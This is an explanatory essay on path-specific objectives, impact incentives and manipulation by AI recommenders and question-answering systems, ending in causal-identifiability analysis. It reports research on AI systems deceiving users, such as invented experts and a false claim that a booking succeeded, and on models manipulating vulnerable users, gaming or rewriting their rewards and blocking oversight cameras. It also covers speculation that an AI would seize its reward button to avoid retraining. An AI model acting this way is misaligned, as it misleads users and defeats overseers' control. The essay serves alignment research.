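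An accurate recommender shows the same topics more often, so in this simulation doing the task better also makes preferences drift faster. Farquhar and colleagues describe a more worrying possibility, in which the posts that most interest a user now would also radicalise them. A recommender that served the user's present interests would then radicalise them as a side effect.

The experiment measured how far users' preferences moved but not whether the users were worse off. Unlike in the barging world, the researchers had no corrected score that counted the harm because, as they acknowledge, they do not really know how users' preferences should develop.

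### Impact incentives

The instrumental control incentive does not cover these side effects. In 2020, Carey and colleagues defined incentives to control a variable and to respond to one. A later version of this work, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, which is a chapter of Carey's thesis, adds the impact incentive.

To define it, choose a baseline policy $\pi'$, a measure of distance $\delta$ and a threshold $c > 0$. There is an incentive to impact a variable $W$ if every optimal policy $\pi$ makes $W$ differ from its baseline value by more than the threshold:

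$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\delta(W^{\pi},\, W^{\pi'})\,\big] > c.$$

Whether an agent has an incentive to impact $W$ depends only on whether doing the task as well as possible changes $W$. In the calculation above, the best policy under the path-specific objective raises the user's interest in the favourite topic to 0.56, while random articles leave it at about 0.155 on average. The recommender therefore has an incentive to impact this interest for any threshold up to 0.4, although it has no instrumental control incentive over it.

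The corresponding test on a causal diagram requires both $W$ and a utility node to be downstream of the decision $D$:

$$W \dashleftarrow D \dashrightarrow U.$$

If $W$ is not downstream of the decision, there is no impact incentive, because every policy leaves $W$ the same. There is also none if no utility node is downstream of the decision, because every policy is then optimal, including the baseline. For any other diagram, we can construct an example with an impact incentive. Let the decision be 0 or 1, copy it along a chain to $W$ and a chain to a utility node, and let the baseline policy choose 0. The best policy chooses 1, which also changes $W$ from 0 to 1.

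A path-specific objective removes the path from opinions to the score, but posts still affect both, so the diagram still admits an impact incentive over opinions. The same is true of any agent that can do something useful, because its decision must affect its utility. Its diagram therefore admits an impact incentive over everything else the decision affects. Unlike the test for instrumental control incentives, the test for impact incentives cannot help designers tell a dangerous objective from a safe one. To measure a side effect, they need the rules and probabilities behind the arrows, or an experiment.

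Whether a change counts as a side effect can also depend on how intention is defined. Carey compares two tests that give different results for the ordinary recommender, which earns 9 clicks by showing political posts when apolitical ones would earn 5. Under an existing test, from the work of Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, the recommender intends to change opinions if apolitical posts would have done at least as well had the opinions changed anyway. Apolitical posts earn only 2 clicks from a user with strong opinions, well short of 9, so by this test the recommender does not intend the change. Under Carey's new test, the recommender intends the change if political posts would have done no better than apolitical ones had they not influenced opinions. Political posts earn only 4 clicks from a user with mild opinions, fewer than the 5 from apolitical posts, so by this test the recommender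 does intend the change.

By either test, the path-specific recommender does not intend to change opinions, because its score is calculated with opinions held fixed. But it can still change them a great deal. Carey also points out that whether an effect is a means or a side effect can depend on which part of a system an analyst treats as the agent. An effect on the future that looks like a side effect of one component's choices may still be finely tuned to the goal of the whole system.

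### Indifference is not care

An agent that gets no reward for changing people's opinions also gets no penalty for damaging them, just as the barging agent got no penalty for pushing. If a harmful action earns even slightly more reward along the intended path, the agent will choose it, however much it harms the delicate state.

An ordinary agent's incentive to control a delicate state sometimes protects people, and cutting the path removes that protection. Suppose a site has only apolitical posts, some calm and some irritating. A user with mild opinions gives calm posts 5 clicks and irritating ones 5.5. But irritating posts make the user's opinions strong, and a user with strong opinions gives them only 2 clicks.

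| Posts | Clicks actually earned | Score with opinions held mild |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 5 | 5 |
| Irritating | 2 | 5.5 |

An ordinary recommender shows calm posts because it would lose clicks by upsetting the user. The path-specific recommender has no incentive to upset anybody, but it shows irritating posts, which earn fewer clicks and leave the user worse off. A designer who expects an agent to benefit from keeping people calm, healthy or well informed should think carefully before removing its incentive to influence them.

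The agent also has no reason to repair damage caused by others. Suppose a false rumour has made users angry, and the recommender could calm them with a post that corrects it. If that post would earn slightly fewer clicks than another, the recommender shows the other one, because it gets no credit for calming users, even if they would click on more posts afterwards.

Carey recommends path-specific objectives for designers who worry about manipulation by the agent but are happy for users to discover new interests. Impact penalties are better for designers who know how a variable should behave and want the agent to keep it that way. For example, they might want a recommender to suppress posts by political activists who are trying to make users more extreme. For any given level of expected utility, an impact penalty minimizes the agent's impact, as measured by the chosen distance.

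But the designers then have to decide which opinions the agent should defend, a decision path-specific objectives were meant to spare them. Designers may be able to agree on a few narrow protections, such as keeping a shutdown button connected, and reward the agent separately for those, but they can't do the same for everything the agent might damage.

### What the trained network learns

Everything so far assumes that the trained agent pursues its training objective. The proof that a path-specific agent has no instrumental control incentive over a delicate state applies to optimal policies for the path-specific objective. A neural network may fall short of the optimal policy, or may follow it in training for reasons that lead it to behave differently elsewhere.

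In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that trained agents do not usually try to get reward. Reward makes the behaviour that came before it more likely. Suppose trainers press a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot was not thinking about the button at the time, training has not strengthened any desire to press it. The robot might later work out that pressing the button would change its behaviour, but it would have no particular reason to want that.

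One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies the reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training favors agents that want reward no more than agents that want to reach the goal or to touch red things. Evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes, but did not produce people whose main aim is to pass on as many genes as possible.

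Mathematical proofs show that some learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner points out that these proofs assume very thorough exploration. A person who learned this way would be certain to eventually travel across the world for a drug if it was rewarding enough. Real agents don't try everything, and one that did would soon destroy itself.

Turner's argument mainly concerns algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world, and Turner had not yet analysed agents that start as pretrained language models. Turner also expects that intelligent agents may care somewhat about reward, but less than about other things.

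If Turner is right, the earlier objection about fooling the evaluator applies to fewer systems. Turner aimed that objection at agents meant to want high ratings. MONA uses ratings as a training signal, and an agent trained on them may come to care about the task rather than the ratings. Whether it searches for ways to fool its overseer then depends on what it has learned, which nobody can infer from the training objective.

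The argument also gives a different reason to use path-specific objectives. They change which actions training reinforces, and this can help even if the network never learns to pursue a high score as a goal. If a recommender gets no credit for clicks it wins by changing users' opinions, those clicks will not reinforce manipulation.

But a network can also learn a goal that gives it a new reason to influence people. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, says an AI would probably want control of its reward button to keep anyone from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. This incentive comes from the AI's learned goal and its knowledge that people can retrain it, so testing the paths in the training objective would not reveal the incentive.

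### Evidence from recent models

Africa and Ting trained models to write summaries and grade them. The models overrated their own summaries most when those grades were their reward, but a large bias remained without that incentive.

More encouragingly, MONA removed the network's habit of blocking the camera, but the experimenters trained and tested the network in the same small grid. A few of the language models that Denison and colleagues tested still rewrote their own reward function when given a task outside their training.

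The OpenAI agents that carried out the July 2026 break-in appeared interested in how they were scored, which raises doubts about Turner's expectation that reward will be a minor concern for trained agents. But an agent might study the scoring program because it wants to complete its task and is unsure what the task requires, so the incident does not settle what the agents wanted.

None of these experiments tested whether a model trained to disregard its influence on people's opinions still does so in new situations. The cat and panda example could be used to test this, by training a recommender only on single-post sessions and then running it on sessions with five posts. In a single-post session, cats score higher than pandas, 0.5 to 0.4, whether the recommender has learned to serve users' present interests or to get as many clicks as it can. In a five-post session, a recommender that has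 learned to serve present interests keeps showing cats, while one that plans ahead for clicks switches to pandas. Training on longer sessions with the path-specific score would penalize that switch, but it would remain uncertain whether the recommender disregards ways of influencing users that training did not include.

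## Deciding which human reactions count as intended

Designers who want to train an agent on a path-specific objective must first draw the causal diagram and decide which of its variables are delicate. Farquhar and colleagues list both tasks among the limits of their method, because it is often unclear how to divide the world into variables, and choosing the delicate ones is a complicated ethical decision. The recommender examples made this look easy because they had one node for the user's opinions, and the designers wanted to give the agent no credit for changing any of them.

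### Five reasons why a state is hard to reward

Farquhar and colleagues give five reasons why designers may be unable or unwilling to write a reward for some part of the world. Any ranking of the possible outcomes may be indefensible, as with political views. The ranking may also be too vague to trust designers with, as with moods, where a designer might end up rewarding constant excitement. The agent may be able to alter the program that computes the reward. The law may forbid the reward, as with share prices. A division of roles may require the agent to disregard some of its effects, much as judges may have to apply the law and ignore the political consequences.

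Moods and opinions lack the clear boundaries of a reward program or a share price. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask how designers can tell which aspects of a person a system may influence. They also point out that market manipulation is illegal in the United States only if it is intentional, while the United Kingdom does not require intent. A trading agent with no incentive to move prices could therefore still break British rules if its ordinary trades gave a false impression of demand.

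### An AI that only answers questions

The problem is sharpest for an AI that does nothing except answer questions. Nearly everything useful it does passes through a reader's beliefs:

$$\text{answer} \to \text{reader's belief} \to \text{rating}.$$

Suppose readers ask whether to repair or replace an old boiler, then rate the answer out of 10. They give it 8 if it convinces them and 2 if it leaves them unsure. A sound argument convinces 70 percent of readers, so its average rating is $0.7 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 2 = 6.2$. A recommendation that the AI attributes to an invented heating engineer convinces 90 percent, so its average is 7.4. With a blank answer as the default, the possible objectives give the following scores.

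| Answer | Full credit for changing beliefs | No credit for changing beliefs | Credit only for persuasion by argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sound argument | 6.2 | 2 | 6.2 |
| Invented engineer | 7.4 | 2 | 2 |

If influence through the belief node counts as intended, the AI learns to invent engineers, but if it doesn't count, the AI has no reason to prefer a sound argument to a blank page, as in the second signalling game of Sahbane and colleagues. Choosing a different default for the beliefs would not help. If the designer fixed them at whatever an honest answer would have produced, every answer would score 6.2.

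Carroll and colleagues make a similar point against proposals to treat all intentional influence on people as manipulation. Their example is a system that chooses the order of maths exercises, which is meant to change what students believe and would be useless if it didn't try to. They add that a person can consent to influence, for instance by asking a recommender for help learning mathematics.

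The designers of the question-answering AI want the values in the last column of the table. To calculate them, they must replace the single node with two, one for persuasion by argument and one for persuasion by trickery.

### Asking what the AI intended

The AI's intention is one candidate for separating the two. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, under which an agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

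In symbols, an agent with policy $\pi$ intends a set of outcomes $Y$ if there is an alternative policy $\hat\pi$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\big],$$

and no smaller set would do. The right side is the utility of the alternative policy when the outcomes in $Y$ are those that $\pi$ would have produced. $W$ specifies the circumstances in which they are held at these values. This lets the definition exclude lucky accidents. If a user falls asleep with a video running, the recommender gains viewing time but did not intend to, because the user would have fallen asleep whatever it showed.

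By this definition, the AI intends to convince its readers about the boiler whichever method it uses. A blank page guaranteed to convince the same readers as the sound argument would earn 6.2, and one guaranteed to convince the same readers as the invented engineer would earn 7.4. Ward and colleagues also prove that the graph test for intention is the same as the one for an instrumental control incentive, so the test for intention also can't distinguish argument from trickery in a diagram with a single belief node.

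They also use the definition to test for intent experimentally, by guaranteeing the outcome and seeing whether the agent changes its behaviour. When a user who feared a heart attack asked GPT-4 about chewing aspirin, it told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

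In another case, the test, taken literally, gave the strange result that GPT-4 had intended to teach a user to make explosives. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome, and it is hard to write a sentence that has no other effect.

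In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) warns against inferring a motive from a misleading answer. A program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it will trade and conceal the trade a quarter of the time, but nothing in it selects concealment because of its effect on anyone. A better test compares two lies, denying a trade that took place and admitting one that did not. Only the denial protects profits, so a model that favours it over the false admission may be responding to the advantage of misleading people. In experiments on two families of open-weight models, Shkolnikov found deceptive-looking behaviour without such a mechanism, but also found that what the recipient knew could affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer.

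A designer who is choosing paths may not need to settle the question of motive, since training reinforces whatever earns a high rating.

### Asking whether the belief is false

Carroll and colleagues report broad agreement that deception means intending someone to believe what the deceiver thinks is false. Sahbane and colleagues used a test of this kind in their signalling games. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception by its effects rather than by intention. A signal is deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs that lead the receiver to act in the sender's favour. "False" means contrary to what the sender believes, so the designer would still have to find out what the AI believes.

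A test for false beliefs catches many lies but does not distinguish argument from trickery. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to stop you from boarding a plane by telling you about recent crashes that really happened. The invented engineer may give the right advice about the boiler, and a sound argument from incomplete evidence may lead to the wrong advice. The designer could check every statement in an answer as well as its conclusion, which would catch the invented engineer but not the person describing the crashes, because those statements are true.

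### Asking how the influence works

Many definitions of manipulation concern the method of influence rather than its result. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) contrasts persuasion, which can work through reasons a person consciously evaluates, with manipulation, which often hides the influencer's intentions or exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses. In *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, Ward and colleagues mention a definition of manipulation as intentional and covert influence. Under this definition, an agent that isn't trying to influence preferences can't be manipulating them. A reader of their post objected that "covert" is subjective, since any content will appeal to somebody's biases and emotions.

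Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They call influence persuasion if people know about it and agree to it, and coercion if people know about it but don't agree. But few people understand how an AI system chooses its output, so much of what such systems do may already count as covert, including giving sound arguments.

*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) notes that many researchers doubt whether manipulation has to be hidden. It also rejects the idea that manipulation is whatever bypasses rational thought, since people believe much of what others tell them without consciously weighing it, and this is rarely manipulation. This matters for a question-answering AI because many readers consult it so that they don't have to work out the answer themselves. If its objective excluded every path that bypasses the reader's reasoning, the AI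 would get no credit for correctly telling someone the boiling point of ethanol.

Researchers can check the text for manipulation instead of trying to observe the reader's thinking. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) used a language model to search conversations about public policy for manipulative cues such as appeals to fear or guilt. This search found them in 30.3 percent of responses when the experimenters had explicitly steered the model being tested towards using them, and in 8.8 percent when they had not. A designer could withhold credit from answers that contain such cues, but some good answers should alarm the reader, such as an accurate warning that the old boiler is leaking carbon monoxide.

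### Channels that people built

In a short forum post, Donald Hobson proposed a rule that does not mention beliefs. It would let an AI exert influence only through channels that people have deliberately made good at carrying it. An AI connected to a robot could use the wires and motors, because engineers designed them to carry commands. It could not use row-hammer, an attack that accesses computer memory so intensively that electrical interference changes neighbouring data. That channel exists because of physics, and nobody designed it to carry anything.

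A commenter asked what a channel is and how anyone would tell that one had been optimized to carry influence. Without the words "by humans", the rule would seem to let an AI modify a virus to kill people, because evolution has made viruses very good at getting into cells and taking them over. Hobson answered that the AI could use this channel only if a person had deliberately built a connection to it, so the AI couldn't invent its own DNA printer.

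Hobson thought combinations of channels were a bigger problem. One person may give the AI access to the internet, and another may run a website where any visitor can execute code. Together they create a route that neither wanted or knew about. Hobson could not say whether using it would break the rule, and had only an intuition that needed a mathematical definition.

Even with a definition, the rule would not help much with the boiler. It might stop an AI from exploiting a fault in the reader's screen, but people have developed language to persuade each other by every method, including flattery and invented experts, so sound arguments and tricks reach the reader through the same channel.

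### Models trained on users' reactions

These distinctions matter in practice because developers now train models on the reactions of ordinary users. For *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers collected "Love" reactions from Meta AI chatbot users and trained a reward model on a million examples, alongside separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The reactions were common in conversations about bonding with the AI, and users often gave them to end a conversation warmly, so they may reflect a user's feelings as much as the quality of an answer.

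Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested where such training can lead by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users discussed personal problems, and some of them gave good ratings for encouragement to take drugs or steal. Even when only 2 percent of users did this, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxicity, the trained model scored no differently from the original.

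The same reaction can be intended from one user and unintended from another. Most users' gratitude is a fair sign that the advice helped, but gratitude from the other 2 percent rewards harm. A diagram with one node for gratitude can't represent this difference.

In another setting, the model had to book tickets, but its booking tool failed. Users could not see the error and tended to give bad ratings when told about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lies stopped, but the model learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A filter that looks for lies would miss this question because it contains no false statement. Adding safety training data did not help much in the settings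 where the researchers tried it, even when it made up three quarters of the data.

Williams and colleagues did not try a path-specific objective, but the booking task shows how one might work. The computer's log records that the booking failed, so a designer could score every reply as if the user had seen the error message. Lying about the booking would then not raise the AI's score. Talking the user out of the trip still might, because a person who no longer wants to travel cares less about a failed booking. The designer could also hold the user's travel plans fixed, but then the AI would get no credit for warning the user about a hurricane.

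The main weakness of the experiments is that the users were language models instructed to reward particular behaviour. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of real users may behave similarly, and that this is enough. They found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Paid raters may be harder to exploit, since a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer and so can't adapt its tactics to them.

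### Finding out what people believe

After choosing the right nodes, a designer still has to measure them, at least in part, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that this can be hard for psychological states. The most direct method is to ask people, but a reader who believed the invented engineer will say that expert advice was convincing, and so will a reader convinced by a real expert. Carroll and colleagues add that people tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, so asking whether an AI changed their behaviour may produce too many positive answers.

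They see more promise in asking people what influence they want. A social network could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. Designers could use the answers to mark paths as intended without deciding for everyone which opinions are good. But the network would have a financial interest in ignoring some of the answers, and users might approve of how they have changed because the network had already influenced their views.

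The AI may also use different concepts from its designers. People distinguish beliefs from preferences, but a model may not represent them separately. Its planning might also affect a reader's state of mind without including any recognizable plan to do so.

### Carey's assessment

In a 2024 thesis, Carey, who helped develop both the graph test and path-specific objectives, considers why few researchers have applied these ideas to working systems. To keep a recommender from exploiting its users' preferences, designers need to know either how the recommender predicts it will change those preferences or how they would develop naturally. Most advanced AI systems don't use an explicit causal model that could supply the predictions, and learning how preferences would develop naturally may require expensive data about users.

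Designers might be able to get the diagram from the AI itself. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent able to do well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. Carey replies that real systems can't cope with every possible change, so they may have learned only parts of it. What they have learned is spread over thousands or millions of numerical weights, so designers can't easily read or edit it. Carey suggests testing whether advanced agents contain causal models and looking for better ways to extract them.

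The graph test also does not show how strong an incentive is, which is mostly what the designer of a question-answering AI wants to know. The diagram is the same whether trickery would raise the AI's average rating by 1.2 points, as in the boiler example, or by a hundredth of a point. Carey therefore recommends starting from a particular safety problem and using incentive concepts where they help, rather than developing the concepts first and then looking for applications. The strength of an incentive is also hard to measure, because the definition compares what happens to a person under one action with what would have happened to the same person under another.

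## Estimating effects in worlds that never occur

Even if the designers have drawn the right graph and chosen the right delicate variables, they still have to predict the agent's reward in a world where its action changed one thing and left another untouched, and that world may never occur. To score political posts for the user in the earlier example, they need the number of clicks from someone who sees those posts but still holds the mild opinions they would have had after seeing apolitical posts. If political posts always make opinions strong, the site's logs contain no such user.

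### Swords and maces

In 2021 Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman used a mobile game to show how such a prediction can go wrong. The game's makers want to sell weapons, and a patent filing describes doing this by matching a new player against a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, concludes that the weapon caused the loss, and buys it. An AI that chooses opponents and earns reward for purchases would learn to do the same. To prevent that, the designers treat the player's ranking of the weapons as delicate, and have the AI predict purchases from the ranking the player held before the match.

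Holding the player's ranking of the items at its original value sometimes works. Suppose the shop sells a useless wooden spoon, a longsword, and a flashy sword that is no better than the longsword but costs more. The player knows all this at the start. Losing to either sword teaches the player that swords are useful, and losing to the flashy one also makes the player overrate it. With the ranking held fixed, the AI predicts that the player will buy the cheaper longsword in both cases, so it gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword.

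Suppose a mace replaces the flashy sword. It is just as flashy and also no better than the longsword, but it handles differently, and a player who loses to one starts to learn how to use it. The match therefore changes the player's skill and ranking together. If the longsword costs 5 dollars and the mace 20, the AI's data look like this.

| Opponent's weapon | Skill the player gains | Player's ranking afterwards | Purchase |
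|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Weapons equal | 5 dollars |
| Mace | Mace | Mace better | 20 dollars |
| Mace | Mace | Weapons equal | Never observed |

Computing the objective requires the value in the last row. A predictor that attributes purchases to ranking puts 5 dollars there, and one that attributes them to skill puts 20. Both fit the data perfectly. With the second predictor, the AI chooses the opponent with the mace, as an ordinary agent would. It ignores rankings as instructed, but skill acts as a proxy for them.

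A compromise between the two predictors doesn't help. If the predictor attributes a share $w$ of the extra 15 dollars to ranking, it predicts $5 + 15(1-w)$ dollars for the last row, so the opponent with the mace wins for every $w$ below 1. A common fitting method, which keeps the coefficients as small as possible, would set $w = 1/2$ and predict 12.50 dollars.

With enough data, the AI might find a few players who faced the mace and kept their original ranking. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace because it looks good. The AI would then choose everyone's opponents based on what the artist did. Players whose rankings stay the same after the match are unusual, so they are a poor guide to what other players would buy if their rankings also stayed the same.

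### Side effects and misplaced credit

Tom Everitt, who had helped propose this kind of objective, agreed that an agent without a control incentive over rankings could still change them as a side effect, especially when rankings and reward are statistically dependent. His team had just renamed "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong replied that the danger was greater, because the agent could learn to behave as if it were manipulating the rankings specifically. Everitt accepted that there might be subtleties.

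Which of them is right depends on why players buy maces. If players buy maces because they have learned to use them, the sales come through an intended path and the change in rankings is a side effect, as Everitt said. If players buy maces because they overrate them, the AI's predictor attributes sales to skill when the rankings caused them, and training reinforces manipulation. The proof that a path-specific agent has no incentive to control rankings doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the agent's score comes from the correct causal model.

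Koen Holtman, who had extended such objectives to agents that take many actions, objected that Armstrong and Gorman's graph left out the direct arrow from the match to purchases. For example, an opponent who steals everything the player owns forces the player to buy replacements. Holtman also drew a separate arrow between skill and ranking, so that the designers could hold skill at its original value as well and it would no longer serve as a stand-in. They could do the same for any other variable they found on the way to purchases, but each one would leave the AI less able to increase sales. Holtman remarked that if they went on long enough, it would be easier to choose opponents at random.

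Holding skill constant works only if the designers have noticed that it is a stand-in. They could instead collect the missing data. Some players could practise with the mace against a weak opponent, which would teach them the skill without making the mace look powerful. Others could watch an advertisement that praises the mace but teaches no skill. If only those who saw the advertisement buy maces, ranking drives purchases. For recommenders, Carey and colleagues suggested learning from users who each saw only one post. Holtman thought this would work but would leave so little data that the recommendations might become much worse.

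### The recanting witness

These experiments are enough for the mace because the designers know the player's original ranking and only need to learn what players with that ranking buy. A policy baseline requires more information because it uses the ranking this particular player would have had after a default match, and nobody has observed that ranking.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when experiments can determine a path-specific effect. They assumed that the researcher could run any experiment that sets some of the variables and records the rest, with unlimited data. An effect is identifiable if it has the same value in any two models with the same graph and the same experimental results.

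Let $X$ be the action and $Y$ the reward. The effect is not identifiable if some variable $W$ between them meets three conditions:

- a path that the designer keeps leads from $X$ to $W$;
- a path that the designer keeps leads from $W$ to $Y$;
- another path from $W$ to $Y$ is one that the designer has cut.

Avin and colleagues call $W$ a recanting witness because along the kept path it behaves as if the agent had taken the new action, and along the cut path as if the agent had taken the default. If the graph contains no such variable, the effect is identifiable, provided that each outside factor affects only one variable. Farquhar and colleagues restate the theorem with a stray "no", which makes the effect unidentifiable when there is no recanting witness, but they apply the theorem as originally stated.

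The example in the 2005 paper is AZT, a drug for AIDS that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, but headaches affect it only through painkillers. Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the painkillers they would have taken without it. Cutting the arrow from AZT to headaches gives the same effect as cutting the one from painkillers to survival, so the probability of survival is

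$$\sum_h P(S_{a,h} = 1)\,P(H_{\bar a} = h),$$

where $S$ is survival, $H$ is headaches, $a$ is taking AZT and $\bar a$ is not taking it. One experiment that sets AZT and headaches supplies the first factor, and another that withholds AZT supplies the second.

The same question about antibiotics has no such answer. It concerns a patient who has the pneumonia AZT causes but takes the antibiotics for whatever pneumonia they would have had without AZT. Pneumonia is the recanting witness because it affects survival both directly and through antibiotics.

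For AI agents, this pattern is normal in any task with more than one step. In the general model of Farquhar and colleagues, the action changes the rest of the state, which affects later rewards along a kept path and the delicate state along a cut one. In the earlier discussion group example, membership gives a user more to click on, which the designers are willing to count, but also changes the user's opinions. Medical statisticians who study repeated treatments face the same difficulty, and *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (2026) still treats the recanting witness as a general obstacle.

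### The same users or the opposite ones

A simplified version of the discussion group shows why experiments can't help. A site shows each user either a default post ($A=0$) or a new one ($A=1$). Let $W=1$ if the user joins the group, $Z=1$ if the user shares its views, and $Y=1$ if the user clicks on its debates. Members adopt the group's views and nobody else does, so $Z=W$. Members who disagree with the group would click to argue, and outsiders who agree with it would click out of curiosity. Nobody else clicks, so $Y=1$ exactly when $W \neq Z$.

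Half the users join after either post. Let $E$ be a fair coin that stands for everything else about the user. Two rules for joining fit this fact:

$$\text{same users join: } W = E, \qquad\qquad \text{opposite users join: } W = \begin{cases} E & \text{if } A=0,\\ 1-E & \text{if } A=1.\end{cases}$$

The designers want the agent to get credit for clicks but not for changing views, so they cut the arrow from $W$ to $Z$. The user's views then stay as they would have been after the default post, so $Z = W_0$, while membership responds to the new post and equals $W_1$. The user clicks if $W_1 \neq W_0$. Nobody clicks after the default post, so the path-specific effect of the new post is the probability that $W_1$ and $W_0$ differ. This probability is 0 if the same users join after both posts and 1 if every user joins after exactly one of them.

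Every possible experiment gives the same results under both rules.

| What the experimenter sets | What happens under both rules |
|---|---|
| The post | Half join, views match membership, nobody clicks |
| Membership | Views match membership, nobody clicks |
| Views | Half join, half click |
| Membership and views | Users click if the two differ |

Setting the post as well does not change the last three rows. The experiments show how many people join after each post, but not whether the same people would join after either one, because nobody can see both posts first. Showing someone the other post a week later doesn't help, since by then they have already read the first one and may have joined the group.

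What the agent should do can depend on the answer. Suppose the default post also earns 0.2 clicks per user in some unrelated way. The agent should then show the default post if the same users join and the new post if the opposite users join, but the designers could not learn from any experiment which case holds.

Under the first rule, the post has no effect on who joins, but the problem doesn't depend on this. Avin and colleagues give two models in which the action lowers the probability that $W=1$ from two thirds to one third. Every experiment gives the same results in both models, yet the probability that $Y=1$ in the mixed world is 1 in one model and 5/6 in the other.

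The difficulty affects any claim about what would have happened to a particular person. *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (2025) gives the example of Alice, who received a treatment in a clinical trial and recovered. The trial can show that the treatment helps people on average, but no experiment can show whether Alice would have recovered without it.

### Experiments that build the mixed world

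Experimenters can build some mixed worlds. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) describes auditors who suspect that an AI system for issuing speeding tickets is biased against certain car colours. Colour could also affect tickets through speed, if pedestrians and other drivers react differently to a red car. The auditors want to know how often the AI would issue a ticket if it saw a red car that moved as it would have moved had it been blue. Assigning people cars of different colours would change both what the AI sees and how the traffic behaves. Instead, the auditors film a blue car and recolour it red in the video, so that the AI sees a red car in traffic that reacted to a blue one.

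A recommender's designers could try something similar by showing a user only apolitical posts for a week and then offering a political one. Whether the user clicked on it would depend on the opinions they held after that week. The designers could measure the effect of a single political post this way, but not of a long series, because the political posts would soon start to change the user's opinions.

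The method relies on the AI seeing the colour through the video, separately from everybody on the road. The method can't supply two versions of the same variable. Raghavan and Bareinboim assume that each person or other unit can go through a given causal process only once. A patient who has taken a drug can't undo taking it, and an antidote doesn't restore the patient's original state, since they may have developed a tolerance. For the discussion group, the experimenter would need each user to make the same decision about joining twice, once after each post. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) likewise describes counterfactuals that require a second version of one variable.

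Better experimental design will not solve this problem. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) proves that if no physical procedure could sample a counterfactual quantity, even with every intervention of the video-editing kind available, then no combination of other experiments can determine it exactly. An exact answer requires assumptions beyond the causal graph.

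### Simulators

Farquhar and colleagues note that path-specific effects are identifiable in a simulator, because it can rerun the same user with the same random numbers and record both decisions about joining. This gave the right answer in the barging world, where the simulator was the agent's whole environment.

A simulator of real people is different, because someone has to write or train it. A programmer would get an effect of 0 with the rule $W=E$ and 1 with the other rule, and both programs would match all the data that anyone could collect about real users. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) describes the same problem for simulated robots. Two models can produce the same visible movements from different hidden friction or contact, and so give different predictions of what would have happened had the robot acted differently. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026)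 makes the choice explicit by putting both worlds into one probability model, which has to specify how a coin toss in one world relates to the toss in the other.

A bigger or more accurate network doesn't solve the problem either. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that models trained only to predict what follows each action can't determine what would have followed a different action, however much data they have. Generative models have the same limitation. One can infer the random input behind an observed outcome and reuse it with another action to get a counterfactual, but relabelling the random inputs separately for each action would change that counterfactual without changing any of the model's predictions.

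### Assumptions and bounds

Researchers commonly assume that, given the relevant background facts, what a person would do in one world is independent of what they would do in the other. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) lists a condition of this kind among those that make nested counterfactuals identifiable. For the discussion group, the assumption means tossing a separate coin for each post, so membership differs half the time and the effect is 0.5. That value is wrong under both of the rules above. The assumption is also implausible for people, since somebody who readily joins groups after one post will probably do so after another.

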